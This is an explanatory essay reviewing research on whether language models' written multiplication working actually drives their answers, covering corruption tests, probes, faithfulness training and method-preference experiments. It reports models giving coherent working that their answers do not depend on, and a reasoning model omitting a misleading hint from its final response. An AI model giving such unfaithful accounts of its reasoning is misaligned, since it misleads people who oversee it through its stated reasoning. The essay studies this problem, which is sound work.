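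In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, researchers at New York University tested how often a model's answer comes from the partial products it writes out. They gave about 3,000 two-digit problems to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, general-purpose models with no extra training on multiplication, and kept a fifth of the problems for the final test. The prompt asked for long multiplication and showed the layout for 39 × 44, with the partial products 156 and 1,560, their sum of 1,716, and 1,716 again as the final answer.

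### Changing 161 to 165

After the model writes its partial products, the researchers add a random nonzero whole number from −9 to 9 to one of them and let the model write the sum. If 161 becomes 165, a model that adds the written numbers should write 165 + 230 = 395, while a model that gets its answer from the factors should still write 391. In a separate run, they change the other partial product instead. If 230 becomes 233, the two predictions are 394 and 391.

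The model counts as using its working if its sum exactly matches the altered numbers in either run. This rule is lenient because a model that writes 395 in the first run and 391 in the second passes, even though changing the 230 had no effect on its answer.

The number 395 appears nowhere in the test's text, so the model cannot copy it. Copying has made the results of other experiments that alter written working misleading. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on school word problems. When Liu kept the working correct but replaced the result at its end with a wrong number, a Qwen model repeated the wrong number 92% of the time and got only 7.6% of the problems right. When Liu cut off the working before the result first appeared, the same model got 39.9% right. The model could often finish the calculation itself, but it usually copied the final number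 when one was present.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) reports a similar effect in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Corrupting the last third of the working lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when the working ended with a statement of the answer, but by only 4 points without that statement. So if researchers changed the sum of 161 and 230 from 391 to 395 and the model then answered 395, they would learn very little about whether it can add.

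When the model still answers 391 after 161 is changed to 165, the result is harder to interpret than an answer of 395. The New York University researchers call the unchanged answer direct recall, but it shows only that the model did not use the altered number. The model could have recalled 391, combined rules about the answer's size and remainders, or worked out 23 × 7 again internally and ignored the 165. Garcia recommends also testing the model on the question alone. If Qwen3-8B could rarely solve these problems without written steps, recall would be unlikely to explain the unchanged answers. The study does not report this comparison for multiplication.

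### Training a probe on the results

Altering every solution twice is slow, so the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the result of the test. For each training problem, they paired the label, "uses its working" or "recalls the answer", with the model's activations just before it wrote the sum, the last point at which the model can determine the number. The probe then classifies new solutions from their activations alone.

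On held-out examples, the probes agreed with their labels 83% to 91% of the time across three tasks, including multiplication. A probe that only detected whether the model was likely to be right might also match the labels well, so the researchers compared two groups of solutions. In the first, the model used its working but got the wrong answer because it had miscalculated a partial product. In the second, it did not use its working but got the right answer. The first group scored higher, by 0.585 to 0.340 for Qwen3 and by 0.595 to 0.496 for Gemma 2, whereas a probe that tracked correctness should have scored the second group higher. This is good evidence that the Qwen3 probe was not just detecting correctness, and weaker evidence for the Gemma 2 probe, where the gap is small.

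The researchers also measured whether the model attends to the partial products while it writes the sum. This attention measure agreed with the corruption test on 73% of solutions for Llama, 65% for Qwen3 and 78% for Gemma 2. For Qwen3, it did no better than assuming that the model always used its working, which would have agreed with the corruption test on 66.3% of solutions.

### How often the answer depended on the working

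The study compares these verdicts with the text the model wrote. The working counts as coherent if the two partial products add up to the final answer, even if one of them is wrong. For example, 151 + 230 = 381 is coherent.

| Share of test solutions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent working, and the answer depends on it | 12.2% | 58.4% | 54.4% |
| Incoherent working, but the answer depends on it | 26.2% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
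| Coherent working, but the answer does not depend on it | 7.9% | 23.6% | 15.8% |
| Incoherent working, and the answer does not depend on it | 53.7% | 10.2% | 23.8% |
| *Correct answers* | *34.7%* | *76.3%* | *62.9%* |

A solution is most misleading to a reader when the working is coherent but the answer does not depend on it, because the reader cannot tell this from the text. Such solutions make up 23.6% of all Qwen3's solutions and 15.8% of Gemma 2's. Among coherent solutions only, they make up 29% for Qwen3 and 23% for Gemma 2.

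A model's working can be incoherent even when its answer depends on it, because the model can make a mistake when adding the partial products. In one of the study's examples, Qwen3 multiplies 62 by 79 and correctly writes 558 and 4,340, but gives their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. The probe indicated that the model was adding the written numbers.

According to the study's main text, these classifications came from the probe, but an appendix reports the same Qwen3-8B figures as results of the corruption test itself. If they came from the probe, its errors could account for part of the smaller categories.

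### Recall or a slip in the addition?

A model that adds 165 and 230 but makes a mistake might write 385. That is neither the sum of the altered numbers nor the original answer, and the study describes the treatment of such cases in three ways that don't agree:

| Sum after the change to 165 | Main text | Appendix on how the labels work | Appendix on the probe's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 395 | uses its working | uses its working | uses its working |
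| 391 | recalls the answer | recalls the answer | recalls the answer |
| 385 | recalls the answer | not mentioned | uses its working |

In the main text, every answer except an exact match counts as recall. One appendix covers only exact matches and unchanged sums, but in another, any change in the answer counts as using the working. If the main text is right, some answers counted as recall are cases where the model used the partial products but added them incorrectly.

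The table of results allows a rough estimate of how often slips in addition alone would make a model count as recalling. Suppose a model always adds the written numbers, so that every incoherent solution contains a slip, and that it slips independently and just as often on altered numbers. It would then count as recalling only if it slipped in both runs. Qwen3-8B's working is incoherent in 18.1% of cases, so it would slip in both runs in 0.181², or about 3%, of cases. The last row uses the study's results for a larger model, Qwen3-14B.

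| Model | Incoherent working | Apparent recall expected from slips alone | Apparent recall in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% | 64% | 61.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.8% | 9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1% | 3% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.6% | 3% | 54.4% |

For Gemma 2 and both Qwen3 models, slips explain only a small part of the apparent recall. Even if a model always slipped on the same problems, the expected share would rise only to the figure in the second column, which is still too low to explain the recall. Slips could explain the rest only if the models made many more mistakes on altered numbers than on their own.

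Slips alone could account for all of Llama's 61.6%, so that figure is not good evidence of recall. Llama's accuracy provides separate evidence. It got 34.7% of the answers right, but its working was coherent in only 20.1% of cases, so in at least 14.6% of cases it gave the correct answer after writing partial products that did not add up to it. A slip would rarely produce the correct answer by chance.

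A difference in notation could also explain the apparent incoherence. Many people write the second partial product of 23 × 17 as 23, shifted one column to the left, instead of 230. If Llama did this and the researchers' program read the number as 23, correct working would look incoherent. The example in the prompt includes the final zero, but the study does not report how reliably the models followed that format.

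Reporting the wrong sums separately would be an easy way to settle whether the answer comes from the partial products. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) did something similar in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B to write out every digit product, carry and partial product, then changed one number in its working on four-digit problems. They counted a change as successful only if the final answer matched the result of correct arithmetic from the altered number.

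In one case, the model was working out 8,493 × 7 = 59,451, where 3 × 7 = 21 carries a 2. The researchers changed the 2 to a 4, and the model wrote 59,471, as predicted. When a change did not have the predicted effect, they checked whether the model had added wrongly, copied a number wrongly, written a partial product that conflicted with its own digits, or taken a shortcut. Shortcuts were the most common cause, usually when one of the numbers was 0 or 1. In 7,967 × 1,000, for example, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit in the working, but the model still gave the original partial product. It had apparently learned to copy a number when multiplying it by 1.

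A model could take the same shortcut with 23 × 10 = 230, which only requires writing a zero after 23. But Zhu and colleagues trained their model to write out these steps, so we can't infer much about an ordinary pretrained model from how often theirs takes shortcuts.

### Rewarding models for using their working

The New York University researchers then trained the three models to make their written working match their computation. For each problem, they sampled 16 solutions and gave each solution one point for a correct answer and one for agreement. A solution agrees if its working is coherent and the answer depends on it, or if neither is true. They used these scores in two standard training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches the model to prefer high-scoring solutions to low-scoring ones, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each solution's score with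 the average for its group. They also used a simpler method, rejection sampling, in which they kept all the solutions that agreed, right or wrong, and fine-tuned the model on them.

They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 by averaging two scores, one for solutions whose answers depend on the working and one for the rest. For Qwen3-8B before training, these were 0.79 and 0.39, which average 0.59. The table shows the method that raised agreement most for each model:

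| Model | Best method | Agreement before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rejection sampling | 0.587 → 0.692 | 34.7% → 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 0.590 → 0.678 | 76.3% → 84.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | DPO | 0.759 → 0.870 | 62.9% → 78.8% |

Accuracy rose with every method and every model, by 0.7 to 18.5 percentage points, even when the researchers used DPO with the point for agreement as the only reward. They attribute the gains to the models using long multiplication more and recall less. But the reward also encourages correct addition, because a model that uses its working gets the point only if its partial products add up to its answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fewer addition errors, without any change of method.

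To check whether training had changed the models' method, the researchers altered the partial products again, both before and after training. In the cases whose category had shifted towards agreement, this changed 29% of answers before training and 72% after, averaged across the models. The models had evidently come to depend more on their written partial products, and had not merely learned to produce activations that satisfied the probe.

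The size of that increase is less reliable than its direction. The researchers selected these cases because their classification had changed, but some must have changed by chance, since the models' solutions vary between samples and the probe makes mistakes. Selecting such cases would produce some increase even if training had no effect. The measure also counts any change in the answer, so 385 counts as much as 395. Across the whole test set, the researchers found a smaller change in the same direction, which is better evidence because it doesn't rely on this selection. For Qwen3-8B trained with DPO, the largest shift, 7.6% of the test problems, was from coherent working that the answer did not depend on to coherent working that it did.

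The effect was also specific to multiplication. Training on multiplication barely improved agreement on the study's other two tasks, which involved factual questions and misleading hints. On those tasks, successful training mostly changed what the models reported rather than how they reached their answers.

### Larger models and reasoning models

In the appendix to *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Qwen3-14B was more accurate than Qwen3-8B (80.5% against 76.3%), but when a partial product was altered, its answer changed to match less often (45.6% against 66.3%). The larger model also produced more solutions with coherent working that the answer did not depend on (40.3% against 23.6%).

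One plausible reason is that the larger model can solve more two-digit problems without written steps, so it needs them less. Worse addition cannot be the reason, because the two models' written work was incoherent about equally often. The researchers caution against inferring a general trend from one larger model.

They also tested two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, but only on the task with misleading hints. They added a remark such as "I think the answer is (D)" to a multiple-choice question where (D) was wrong, and checked whether the model mentioned the hint when it had influenced the answer. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint somewhere in its output in 91% to 93% of such cases, but in its final response in only 24% to 41%. It also discussed the hint in many cases where the probe found no influence.

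Repeating a hint from the question is different from using a partial product. A reasoning model multiplying 23 by 17 might write 161 and 230, check them and then add them, or it might have already computed 391 before it wrote either number. The hint experiment does not show which of these happens.

### Which method does a model prefer to describe?

Balter and colleagues tested how predictable the openings of worked solutions are to two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. They call this technique forced completion, and it leaves the working unaltered. One opening described column multiplication starting with the ones digits, another described splitting a factor into place-value parts, and a third described rounding and then compensating. A neutral opening described no method beyond solving the problem step by step.

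The score for each opening is its average loss per token:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | the problem and the earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the opening, and a lower loss means that the model finds the text more natural. The researchers averaged the results over several wordings of each opening and over 144 problems:

| Opening | Loss, 30B model | Loss, 235B model |
|---|---|---|
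| Place-value decomposition | 7.02 | 6.38 |
| Rounding and compensation | 7.08 | 6.78 |
| Column multiplication | 7.09 | 7.25 |
| Neutral | 7.53 | 4.91 |

Decomposition beat the other two methods in both models. In the 30B model, its lead over rounding was only 0.06, which makes an average token about 6% more probable. In the 235B model, the neutral opening beat all three methods, and its average token was more than four times as probable as in the decomposition opening. The neutral opening also beat all three methods in both models when the problems were presented as images.

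The models would rarely begin a solution with the exact words of any opening that names a method. A loss of 7.02 corresponds to a probability of less than one in a thousand for a typical token. The scores also depend heavily on phrasing. For the 30B model, the losses for different wordings of the same method typically varied by about 0.4, more than six times the gap between decomposition and rounding.

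The preference also depended little on the problem. Balter and colleagues chose problems that each suited one method, such as 49 × 51 for rounding and 87 × 96 for columns. The most natural opening matched the intended method on 34.0% of the problems for the 30B model and 28.5% for the 235B model, about the same as picking one of the three at random. These rates changed by only a few points when the researchers rewrote the openings in another style. They took this as a sign that the test measures more than wording, but the rates were already close to chance and had little room to fall.

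In another test, the researchers compared a correct step in each method with a plausible but incorrect one. For both models, the correct step scored as more natural on every problem in text form. A model can therefore distinguish a correct step in column multiplication from an incorrect one, even though the opening for that method scores as unnatural.

None of this shows how a model gets 391. The openings contain none of the numbers in the problem, and the measurement ends before any calculation begins. A model could favor the opening "split one factor into place-value parts", write 161 and 230, and still produce an answer that doesn't depend on either number, as Qwen3-8B appears to do in some cases. A model's description of its method can also be wrong, as Claude's account of its own addition was. The problems were also much harder on average, with a mean arithmetic load of 177, compared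 with 16 for 23 × 17.

### Fine-tuning on each method

If a model already multiplies by one of the three methods, we might expect training on that method to help, or at least do little harm. For each method, Balter and colleagues trained a separate version of each model on roughly 850 worked solutions, using LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that leave the original weights unchanged. They then compared each version with the original model on the same 144 problems, for a total of 432 comparisons per model.

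| Results across all three methods | 30B model | 235B model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that became right | 1 | 4 |
| Right answers that became wrong | 113 | 117 |
| Net change in accuracy | −26 points | −26 points |

The researchers examined the errors and found 12 solutions from the 30B model and 8 from the 235B model that left out a partial product. They found none with a dropped carry or an answer of the wrong magnitude.

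Balter and colleagues suggest that the original models have an internal router that chooses among methods, and that this works better than enforcing any single method, but their own control makes this hard to conclude. They trained another version on solutions with the same general style but no method-specific arithmetic, and it also lost many more correct answers than it gained. The damage may therefore come from training the models to imitate artificial solutions, whatever the method. The results also combine the three methods, so they don't show whether training on decomposition did less harm than training on the other two.

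The researchers also compared how training changed the weights, using a scale where 1 means that two changes point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. Changes from training on different methods scored 0.07 to 0.12 in the 30B model and 0.03 to 0.06 in the 235B model. Training twice on the same method with different random seeds gave 0.26 and 0.15, respectively. Balter and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods correspond to distinct mechanisms. But the three sets of solutions also differ in vocabulary and layout, and learning to write three kinds of text would probably require different changes too. The changes reflect what a model had to learn to imitate the new solutions, which may have little to do with how it multiplied before.
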